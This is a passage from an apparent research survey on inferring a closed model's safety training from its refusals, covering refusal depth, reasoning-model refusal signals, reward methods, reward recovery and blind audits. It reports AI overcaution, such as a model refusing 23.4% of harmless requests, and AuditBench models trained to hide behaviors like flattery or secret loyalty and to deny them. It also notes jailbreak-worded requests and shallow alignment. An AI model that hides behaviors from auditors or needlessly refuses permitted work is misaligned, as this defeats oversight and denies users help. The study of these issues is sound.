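Young also defines the harm information at position t as the average variance of hₜ given the tokens before it. Suppose a response to a dangerous request is always safe if it begins with "I" and always harmful otherwise, and the model begins with "I" 90% of the time. The harm information is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at the first token and zero everywhere else. If training raises the 90% to 99%, the first token's harm information falls to about 0.01. The size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional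 to the square root of the harm information there, so the training signal weakens as the model improves.

The theorem depends on a response's harmfulness being determined early. A response about a dangerous subject could open with a harmless overview and become harmful only when it gives exact quantities. Harm information would then be high in the middle of the response, and training would affect the model's behavior that far into the response. Young's analysis also considers each request separately, but a model could be deeply aligned on the requests it was trained on and only shallowly aligned on new ones.

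### What depth suggests about the training examples

Training on ordinary refusal examples should produce shallow refusals, but so should preference training and reinforcement learning. A shallow pattern therefore hardly helps an investigator choose between these explanations. A deeper pattern would be more informative, because it suggests that the developer did something less common.

The best-documented possibility is training on recovery, in which a response starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the training target was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it was a refusal that followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included harmless instructions paired with the original model's own responses, which kept its other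 behavior stable. Afterward, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens. In a test of general helpfulness against an older OpenAI model, the retrained model's win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

This is strong evidence that recovery examples can cause a deeper pattern, since Qi and colleagues compared the same model before and after training on them. The comparison also shows that ordinary training methods can affect later tokens if the examples require it. But an investigator can't assume that every deeper pattern comes from recovery examples.

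All positions in a response share the same weights, so changing the weights to improve the first token also shifts later predictions, even when the shift has nothing to do with safety. Young shows that these incidental changes can keep the divergence between the base and finished models above zero beyond the harm horizon, and warns against treating that divergence as proof of deep alignment. Such changes could account for part of the 0.5 divergence that Bach and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1. A better test of deep alignment is whether the finished model is more likely than the base model to return to a refusal partway through a response.

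Bach and colleagues also examined the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the finished model did. They found more of these tokens after harmful requests than after harmless ones (about 45 compared with 30 at the start, and 35 compared with 25 later), and they interpret them as signs of incomplete safety training. But most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Because each model's probabilities add up to one, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability whenever the two models differ at all. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so the change of version may explain part of the difference.

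A model may also decide later in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a decision. Its divergence from the untrained version is spread over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. By the usual measure, this divergence looks deeper than Llama 2's, but in both models it fades once the decision is made. An investigator should therefore measure depth from the point where the model commits to a decision.

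### The first thinking token in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a request in writing, in a chain of thought, before they answer it. One might therefore expect the first token to matter less.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded each model's hidden state, the internal numbers that represent the text so far, at the first token of its thinking, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers whether the final answer would be a refusal. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second classifier, given only the first word of the thinking, stayed close to chance, scoring at most about 0.60, on GPT-OSS-20B.

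The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end of the input, before the model had written anything. Later thinking seldom changed the outcome. When the researchers sampled several final responses from the first 20% of a chain of thought, the responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71–92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

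Predicting a refusal early doesn't prove that the refusal is already determined. The classifier might be detecting harmful requests, which models refuse more often. This is less likely because it also predicted refusals within the harmful requests and within the harmless ones, but it could still have been detecting subjects that the model usually refuses.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) appears at first to contradict this. The study compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same families, measuring how strongly each hidden state pointed in a direction associated with refusal. This signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read harmful requests, but at the first generated token it stayed strong in the instruction-tuned models and dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

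The two findings can both be true. Ri and colleagues trained their classifier to use anything in the hidden state that predicted the outcome, while Yang and colleagues tracked directions taken from a different model. Information about a coming refusal could remain in the hidden state after the signal in those directions weakens. The drop is not purely a safety failure, because one of the reasoning models showed a similar drop on harmless requests. Relative to the strength of the signal, the gap between the paired models widened by 189% in one pair and by only 20% in another. In the pair with the smaller increase, the reasoning model came from a mathematical version of Qwen but was compared with the general version.

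Yang and colleagues also report that most of the reasoning models' outputs began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. Counting the first words of the thinking would therefore reveal almost nothing about refusals in these models. This fits the near-chance result that Ri and colleagues found for the first visible word.

A whole first sentence can be more informative. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each chain. They then closely examined 32 requests per model for which refusal depended heavily on the chain. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused, and sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

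OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies, whereas the distilled Llama model has no documented safety training of its own. The difference in timing might therefore reflect the training, but with only one model of each kind, it could equally reflect size or design. The first sentences that led the Llama model to refuse or comply had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the association from that teacher. They don't report whether a model with a different teacher would behave differently, and an investigator would need that comparison.

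### What requires open weights and what an outsider can measure

Most of this evidence is out of reach for someone studying a closed model.

| Measurement | What it requires | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words of responses | Repeated ordinary requests | Yes |
| Probability of the first token | An interface that returns token probabilities | Sometimes |
| Divergence from the base model at each token | Token probabilities from both models on the same text | No, because the base model is private |
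| Refusal signal in the hidden state | The model's weights | No |

Not having access to a closed model's hidden state matters because it can reflect how the model was trained. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* compared ways of giving models further safety training. The first thinking token predicted refusals about as well as before when the training examples came from the model's own chains of thought, but its prediction score fell by 0.11 on average when they came from another source. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained three base models in three ways and compared the internal directions associated with refusal. The directions produced by plain refusal examples and by preference pairs were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by examples with written reasoning. The preference training used about 11,000 requests and the other two methods 20,000, so the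 training data may explain part of that difference.

An outsider can still measure the opening words using only ordinary responses, whereas Rager and colleagues' crawler had to control how a response began. The measurement adds one column to the refusal map, for the first few words of each response. Finding rare openings takes many samples. An opening that appears in 2% of responses has a 64% chance of turning up at least once in 50 responses and a 95% chance in 150.

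The investigator can then calculate how quickly the words reveal the outcome. Group the responses by their first k words, and let r be the share of refusals in each group. The remaining uncertainty is

Uₖ = average of r(1 − r),

weighted by the size of each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 50 of 100 responses to one request, so that U₀ = 0.25. Sixty responses begin with "I", and 48 of those are refusals. Of the other 40, which we can treat as one group, two are refusals. This gives U₁ = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.12. If the 48 refusals all continue with "can't" and the 12 answers with "would", U₂ is about 0.02. The drop at each word is Young's harm information with refusal in place of harm.

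This number is misleading for long openings. After ten words, nearly every response may be in a group of its own, so the uncertainty will be zero even if the words predict nothing. Researchers can avoid this by using only openings that appear at least 20 times, or by testing the predictions on a separate half of the responses.

Even a careful measurement can't show whether a model's alignment is shallow. Models with deep and shallow alignment may both begin with "I can't" and refuse, and they would differ only in responses that begin some other way, which are rare in ordinary samples. If 2% of the responses to a harmful request begin as answers, and the model switches to a refusal in half of these, an investigator would see about ten switches in 1,000 responses. These switches are worth recording because people rarely write refusals that way, so a model that often produces them may have been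 trained to recover after starting to answer. But a policy of helping with the safe part of a request can look similar, and so can an output filter that replaces the rest of an answer with a notice. If the model never begins an answer, the absence of switches is little evidence about the depth of its alignment.

If an interface returns token probabilities, a single response can show how likely each opening token was, including tokens too rare to appear in a small sample. The probability of "I" is not a refusal rate, because "I" also begins answers such as "I would keep bleach away from ammonia". If the interface lists only the few most likely tokens, the probabilities of the others remain hidden. The investigator also needs to know whether the probabilities were calculated before or after the temperature setting was applied, because the two can differ considerably.

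Reasoning models add a further difficulty because their first visible word comes after the thinking. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's answers to the same request hardly varied once the chain of thought was fixed, with an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. A closed reasoning model could similarly give the first word of a refusal a probability of 99% after one hidden chain of thought and 1% after another. An investigator must therefore repeat the whole request and average the results to estimate the model's refusal rate, even when the interface returns exact probabilities.

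## Inferring the objective and the training method

Two developers can train on the same requests but reward different responses. For the question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", one developer might reward any refusal, while another rewards any helpful response that leaves out instructions for making toxic gas. Only the second developer's training encourages the model to tell the user to keep bleach away from ammonia. Inferring the objective helps predict how a model will handle requests unlike any in its training data.

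Developers have described several training methods in enough detail to predict the traces each should leave in a model's refusals. Some of these traces appear in real models, but nearly all of them have more than one possible cause.

### Human raters and written principles

Human preference training relies on a reward model that has learned to predict raters' choices. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

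E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

the average score from the reward model minus a penalty, set by β, for moving the model π away from its starting point π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that training the language model directly on the raters' choices has the same optimum.

When a model is trained on human ratings, its objective is the raters' preferences, including ones the developer never intended. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that vague instructions lead raters to rely on their own biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, some raters judging responses to self-harm requests favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

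An investigator could look for scolding, uneven boundaries and local details such as phone numbers, though none of these is specific to human raters. For example, Li and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude Opus 4.6 gives a North American toll-free helpline number. Anthropic trains with both human and AI feedback, so the number could have come from either, or from pretraining text.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human choices with those of an AI model applying written principles. The AI's judgments supply data for instruction tuning and the reward model. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the instructions to the judging model use words such as "toxic" and "harmful" without listing the behavior they cover, so their interpretation is left to the model. The refusal boundary should then follow what the judging model classifies as harmful, and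 refusals should give reasons in broad moral terms.

The Claude models in Li and colleagues' study fit this description, because they usually gave an ethical reason for refusing. But GPT-5.3 and Qwen3-8B did so almost as often, so ethical reasons aren't evidence of Anthropic's method in particular.

### Checklists and policies

OpenAI's rule-based rewards make the objective much more explicit. A grader model judges whether small statements about each response are true, for example that it contains a short apology, says the model can't comply, or criticizes the user. The total reward is

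R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R₀ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability that the grader produces, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights so that responses closer to the policy receive higher totals.

The policy covers how to refuse as well as when. For some categories, the ideal response is a "hard refusal", which is little more than a brief apology and a statement of inability. For requests about self-harm, it is a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining. Training on these rules should produce refusals with the same few ingredients, in combinations that vary by policy category.

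GPT-4o's refusals closely resemble this. They nearly always contained an apology but no reason, and a rule about self-harm could explain the sympathetic sentence that sometimes came first. Mu and colleagues used a simplified example policy, so the match doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way. They also compare their rules to the instructions a developer would give human annotators. If annotators had followed the same instructions, the refusals might have been the same.

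Graders also make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, accuracy on the individual statements ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. A model learns a rule as the grader applies it, so a refusal that departs from the written rule may still result from training on that rule.

Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason about a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how it works:

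1. The developer adds the relevant safety policy to a request and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
2. A judge model that can also see the policy discards examples with unsafe answers.
3. Instruction tuning pairs the original request, without the policy, with the recorded reasoning and answer, so the model learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

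The clearest sign that a model was trained to reason through a safety policy is a mention of policy in its reasoning, but closed models often hide or summarize their reasoning, and the answer may not mention the policy. In one example that OpenAI published, o3 reasoned that "under policy we must refuse" but answered only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that o3 refused sensitive requests directly, without softening, much more often than 11 other models. This weakens the suggestion by Li and colleagues that bare refusals may indicate cruder safety training, because o3 had learned to reason through a detailed policy.

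A model that consults a policy can still answer a request in one phrasing and refuse it in another. In OpenAI's example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same details. Its training had focused on the apparent purpose of the request, which differed between the two versions.

### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method keeps the structure of deliberative alignment, but the grader scores the safety and helpfulness of the response instead of the decision to refuse.

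In instruction tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative.

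Suppose a user asks a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. With invented numbers, a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.18. A general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. Training will favor the overview. If even an overview would be unsafe, a refusal with a reason and an alternative should earn the highest reward, because it is more helpful than a bare refusal.

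Bare refusals should therefore become rare, and partial answers should become common on dual-use subjects, where the same information can be used for good or bad ends. The opening words of a response should also become less reliable for predicting the rest. A phrase matcher would count GPT-5's published answer to the fireworks question as a plain refusal because it begins "Sorry—I can't help", but the answer then gives general safety guidance and offers to draft a checklist.

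Li and colleagues' figures fit these expectations fairly well. GPT-5 gave a reason and supplied an alternative much more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-5.3 supplied alternatives slightly less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, according to OpenAI's paper, Anthropic had trained with a different signal, a preference for responses that follow policy and are more helpful. Two different objectives can therefore produce nearly the same refusal behavior.

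A similar style can appear without any new training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity as it writes. The method aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The test is now whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for it. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still decline if the user states a clear intent to cause harm. Some of the change in refusals between o3 and GPT-5 may therefore come from the new policy rather than the new reward.

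### Why fewer refusals can accompany stronger safety training

OpenAI compared the two objectives using two models, similar in setup to o4-mini, that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were more helpful, by over a point on a scale from 1 to 4. OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two models' averages cover different sets of prompts. This probably explains little of such a large gap, because the models had similar safety rates on malicious prompts.

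Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5's thinking version beat o3 by larger margins, but those two models differ in many other ways.

These results are good evidence that an objective which discourages bare refusals doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained to refuse receives 100 dual-use requests. It refuses 60 and fully answers 40, 12 of them with dangerous detail. Its successor, trained on safe completions, refuses 15, partly answers 65 and fully answers 20, and only five of its 85 answers contain dangerous detail. The refusal rate falls from 60% to 15%, while the number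 of dangerous answers falls by more than half.

A judge with a broader definition of refusal could report a rise instead of this fall. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* counts a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. Under that rule, many or all of the 65 partial answers would be refusals, and the rate could rise from 60% to 80%. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale of refusal severity, where declining the exact request but offering a useful alternative is only level 2. Such a scale would show that the successor refuses more gently, but not whether its responses are safer.

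Investigators should therefore also grade each response for dangerous content and for usefulness. If refusals fall and dangerous responses become more common, weaker safety training is a plausible explanation. If partial answers replace refusals and dangerous responses do not increase, a change of objective is more likely. Counting unsafe responses alone would miss differences in severity. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

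### Expected traces and their other causes

The table lists the expected traces of each method and other ways they could arise.

| Method | Wording | Topics and boundary | Openings | What else could leave these traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference training | Whatever tone raters liked, sometimes overcautious or judgmental | Uneven where instructions were vague | Usually an early refusal | Refusals written by people with similar tastes; pretraining text |
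| Constitutional AI | Reasons in broad moral terms | Follows the judging model's idea of harm | Varied | Human raters who like explanations; distillation |
| Rule-based rewards | The same few ingredients in most refusals | Style changes between policy categories | Often a short apology and a statement of inability | Raters or writers following the same rules |
| Deliberative alignment | Policy terms in the reasoning, perhaps not in the answer | Follows policy categories and the apparent purpose of the request | Largely settled by the hidden reasoning | Distillation from a reasoning model; a policy in the system prompt |
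| Safe completions | Reasons and useful alternatives, few bare refusals | Depends on the detail in the response; partial answers on dual-use subjects | An apology may come before substantial help | Preferences for helpful, policy-compliant responses; training on written explanations; steering as in *ALTSTEER* |

Developers combine these methods, so a model may show traces of several. A low rate of false refusals would not identify any row of the table, since developers can reduce that rate directly. For example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages two scores on harmless requests, one for helpfulness and one from a judge that checks for refusals.

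The most useful test compares responses to dual-use requests, because the two objectives favor different responses to them. A model rewarded for correct refusals should tend to answer fully or decline outright. A model rewarded for safe output should give similar detail whether the request sounds innocent or slightly suspicious, as long as the user hasn't stated a harmful intent. OpenAI's fireworks example doesn't show whether GPT-5 does this, because it includes GPT-5's response only to the innocent-sounding version.

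### Comparing refusals with published rules

An investigator can also compare a model's behavior with its developer's published rules. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, did this for five OpenAI models. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), each given OpenAI's full Model Spec, then judged whether each response complied with it.

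A majority of judges passed all five models' responses for 76% of randomly chosen requests, but for only 18% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. All five models failed on 1.1% of requests in the first group and 5.1% in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to conflicts between the rules. Under one principle, for example, the model should assume good intentions, while others restrict information that could cause harm, so a request with an unclear purpose may have no fully compliant response.

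The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48% to be noncompliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged about 36% to be. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An investigator who used only one judge could overstate or understate how often a model follows its rules by more than ten percentage points.

Even perfect agreement with a rule wouldn't prove that the developer trained on it. Most companies prohibit help with weapons and fraud, so a model trained on another company's rules, or on public safety data, would follow many of the same ones. A company may also write a rule to describe what its models already do.

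Suppose a model trained on a common rule follows it 90% of the time and other models follow it 80% of the time. Seeing the model follow the rule multiplies the odds that the developer trained on it by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Ten such rules would multiply the odds by only about 3.2, and by less if they overlap. A single unusual rule that other models follow only 10% of the time would multiply the odds by 9. The best test therefore uses the developer's most distinctive rules and gives the same requests to other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues checked only OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, so the compliance rates they report don't show how much of the agreement is specific to OpenAI.

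Published rules can also be too loose to identify an objective. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges found every response compliant, so a model rewarded for refusing and a model rewarded for safe help could both follow the rules.

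A model that breaks a rule may still have been trained to follow it. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that principles about factual accuracy took priority. The models may also have learned this refusal from older data that OpenAI never revised.

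A change over time is better evidence. If a developer publishes an unusual new rule, and its next model follows the rule while its previous model and its competitors' models do not, training on the rule is a good explanation. The investigator still has to rule out filters. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that Claude 4 Opus completely refused requests about biology far more often than requests on other subjects, and attributed this to a separate classifier.

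### Recovering a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to a reward function that would explain it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried it on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a known reward. They then searched for a reward function that scored the trained model's output higher than the original model's.

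The researchers tested the recovered rewards on 500 new sentences, half of them toxic. The smaller model's reward classified 84.15% correctly and the larger model's 88.52%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original reward. Both recovered rewards did slightly better on this test than the original, so they can't be exact copies of it.

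*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Llama 2 7B, and compared recovered and original rewards directly. Its method trains a neural network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the model before training. Across five known rewards, the recovered versions ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the originals 83.8% to 87.8% of the time. Results improved considerably as the number of training pairs grew from 5,000 to 50,000, far more than most refusal maps contain.

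In one of their cases, a model trained to be harmless refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Beigi and colleagues broke its recovered reward into separate features and found 19 that were unusually strong in overcautious responses: seven for refusal templates, seven for hedging and deference, and five for safety phrases. Retraining the model with a penalty on such features cut false refusals to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. This is good evidence that the features contributed to the false refusals. But the researchers had to supply labeled examples of overcautious responses, so the method explained a problem they already knew about.

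However, researchers can reproduce a model's behavior without finding its reward. Beigi and colleagues also trained a model directly to prefer the original's responses, without a separate reward function, and it matched the original slightly better than a model trained on the recovered reward did.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much uncertainty about the reward remains. Their method estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it as more pairs of responses arrive. In the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, a model trained on a reward estimated from the first fifth of the data produced evasive, broken text. Training on rewards estimated from more data reduced toxicity about as well as training on the original reward.

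The method was less accurate on helpfulness than on toxicity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the recovered reward preferred the trained model's response in 72.9% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Bou and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, so their distribution over possible rewards can narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward has a different form.

The methods of Joselowitz and colleagues and of Bou and colleagues have a further difficulty with refusals, because the rewards they recover score a response without considering the request. That can work for toxicity, since an insult is toxic after almost any prompt. But a reward for refusing has to depend on both the request and the response, since "I can't help with that" may be the right response to a request about poison gas and the wrong one to the cleaning question.

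All three methods also need responses from the model as it was before the training stage in question, which outsiders can't obtain for a closed model. If they used an older public version instead, the methods would attribute every difference between the two models to the reward, including differences caused by pretraining or size.

### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

Rafailov and colleagues' analysis shows exactly what behavior can reveal about a reward. If training reaches the optimum of the objective given earlier, the reward is

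r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the request. Adding 10 points to every possible response to a request would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Suppose a model refuses the cleaning question 10% of the time before this stage and 90% afterward. The odds of refusal have risen from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for answering by β log 81, or about 4.4β. If β is 0.1, the difference is 0.44, and if β is 0.5, it is 2.2. An outsider who doesn't know β can't tell these two cases apart. If the model had already refused half the time before this stage, the difference would be only about 2.2β, but the finished model would still refuse 90% of the time.

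The outsider also can't tell whether the grader rewarded refusals or penalized answers, because c(x) is unknown. Scores of 1 for refusing and 0 for answering produce the same model as scores of 0 and −1, so claims that a developer "rewards refusal" and that it "punishes harmful answers" may describe the same training.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that several rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well. They also point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same answer to the question being asked. Any reward that fits may be good enough for predicting how often a model will refuse a familiar kind of request, but it may not be good enough for deciding what the developer intended.

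Finite data adds to the ambiguity, because responses that a model almost never writes provide little evidence about their rewards. If a model only ever refuses a request or answers it in full, an investigator can't tell how the grader would have scored a safe partial answer. Joselowitz and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in practice. Eight of the rewards they recovered from the smaller model classified toxic text about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

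## Testing the inference against known training and rival explanations

An investigator who infers a closed model's safety training from its refusals rarely finds out whether the inference was right. The investigator can test the same method on a reference model, whose developer has published its safety training, and count the mistakes.

### Blind tests on reference models

The most useful reference models come with intermediate versions as well as data. The developer of Olmo 3, an open family of models, released versions of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports how the model handled 2,000 adversarial harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, so an investigator can check the refusal measurements before inferring anything from them.

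Anyone checking an inference against published training data still has to read that data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found examples in Olmo's post-training data that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on safety tests after preference training. If the answer key listed only the topics of the refusal examples, an investigator who correctly reported that the training had also taught some compliance would be marked wrong.

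In a blind test, a colleague chooses the model and withholds its name and training data. The investigator writes down each claim with a probability before seeing the data. Error messages, response speed or a model's habit of naming its maker can reveal which model it is. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test that guarded against similar leaks. GPT-6 Astra used only queries to search for flaws that the researchers had planted in medical prediction models. Before starting, the researchers checked for all 32 models that a flawed model answered every call in the same form as its clean version, and they removed anything from error messages that could reveal the flaw. A language model that audits Olmo may also have read about Olmo's data during its own training, which would give it an advantage. Using a new reference model with unpublished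 data avoids that problem.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, give some idea of how often blind audits succeed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write varied inputs, raised this to 58%.

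Success depended on how the models had learned the behavior. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 83–87% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behavior. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger kind of training against confession. Refusal training also relies largely on examples, so the results for those models are probably the better guide, although refusals are at least visible. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would have reported one in an ordinary model. A blind test of refusal methods should therefore include some models without the training in question.

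The results should also be compared with guesses by someone who has seen none of the model's responses. Nearly every safety data set covers weapons and hate speech, so a list of obvious topics will score well on any model. The crawler found 30 of the 36 topics for Tulu 3, which would be less impressive if an informed person could guess 25.

A simple way to score the probabilities is the Brier score,

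B = average of (f − o)²,

where f is the probability the investigator gave a claim and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Suppose an investigator gives ten claims a probability of 90% each and is right about six. The score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Giving every claim 50% would have scored 0.25, so this investigator would have done better to admit knowing nothing.

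### Training small models on rival data sets

Suppose a closed model refuses the question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" It may have been trained on refusals about household chemicals, or on refusals about poison gas only. The investigator can train copies of a small open base model on each kind of data set, send them the requests from the refusal map, and see which copies' refusals are closer to the closed model's.

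Public data sets can supply candidates, though usually less material than their size suggests. In *WildGuard* (2024), 48,783 of the 86,759 training items are requests without a response, which leaves 37,976 pairs that could teach a model how to respond. Researchers can also rerun part of a developer's training. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, repeated the first 100 steps of Olmo 3's instruction tuning with the original data in the original order, and saved the model every 25 steps.

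The choice of base model can distort the comparison. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 25 collections of pretraining data and three separate pretraining runs on each. They gave every resulting base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models of a billion parameters. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 harmful requests worded to get around refusals, and correlated these rates between models. With 20 responses per request, chance alone would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected each correlation r to

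r / √(ρₐρ_b),

where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's rates are between separate samples of its own responses.

Refusals correlated at 0.984 on average between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the pretraining data also differed. Which requests a model refused therefore depended far more on chance differences between pretraining runs than on the pretraining data. A small model trained on exactly the right safety examples could still match a closed model poorly because they started from different base models.

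By contrast, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in overall failure rate, the particular run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though with wide margins of error. So averages over many requests are probably safer to compare than individual requests. Chang and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data, and sharing a pretraining run made almost the same difference (0.178 instead of 0.175). But this doesn't show how much the choice of safety data changes which requests a model refuses, and a replication test depends on that.

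The investigator should therefore train several base models on every candidate data set. In an invented example, three base models trained on the household-chemicals data correlate with the closed model at 0.74, 0.81 and 0.79, and the same three trained on the poison-gas data correlate at 0.77, 0.75 and 0.80. The household-chemicals data do slightly better on average but worse on two of the three base models, so the test doesn't settle which candidate fits better. An investigator with only the second base model would have reported that the household-chemicals data clearly fit better.

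The investigator can test the procedure by treating a reference model as if it were closed and including its real safety data among the candidates. If the procedure can't pick out the real data, the investigator has no reason to trust its results on a model whose data nobody can check.

Even a clear result shows only that a data set is enough to produce the pattern, and the best of three candidate data sets may still be a poor match. Closed models are much larger, and their developers train them in many rounds, often with reinforcement learning that no public data set reproduces. A small model after one round of instruction tuning may react to the word "poison" in a question that a larger model would understand. Small models are better for disproving a claim that a certain kind of data *must* produce a certain pattern than for estimating how often it does so in a commercial model.

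### Refusals learned in pretraining

A refusal can come from a model's weights and still have little to do with safety training. In a 2024 experiment, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it began with a common refusal phrase, so they probably missed some.

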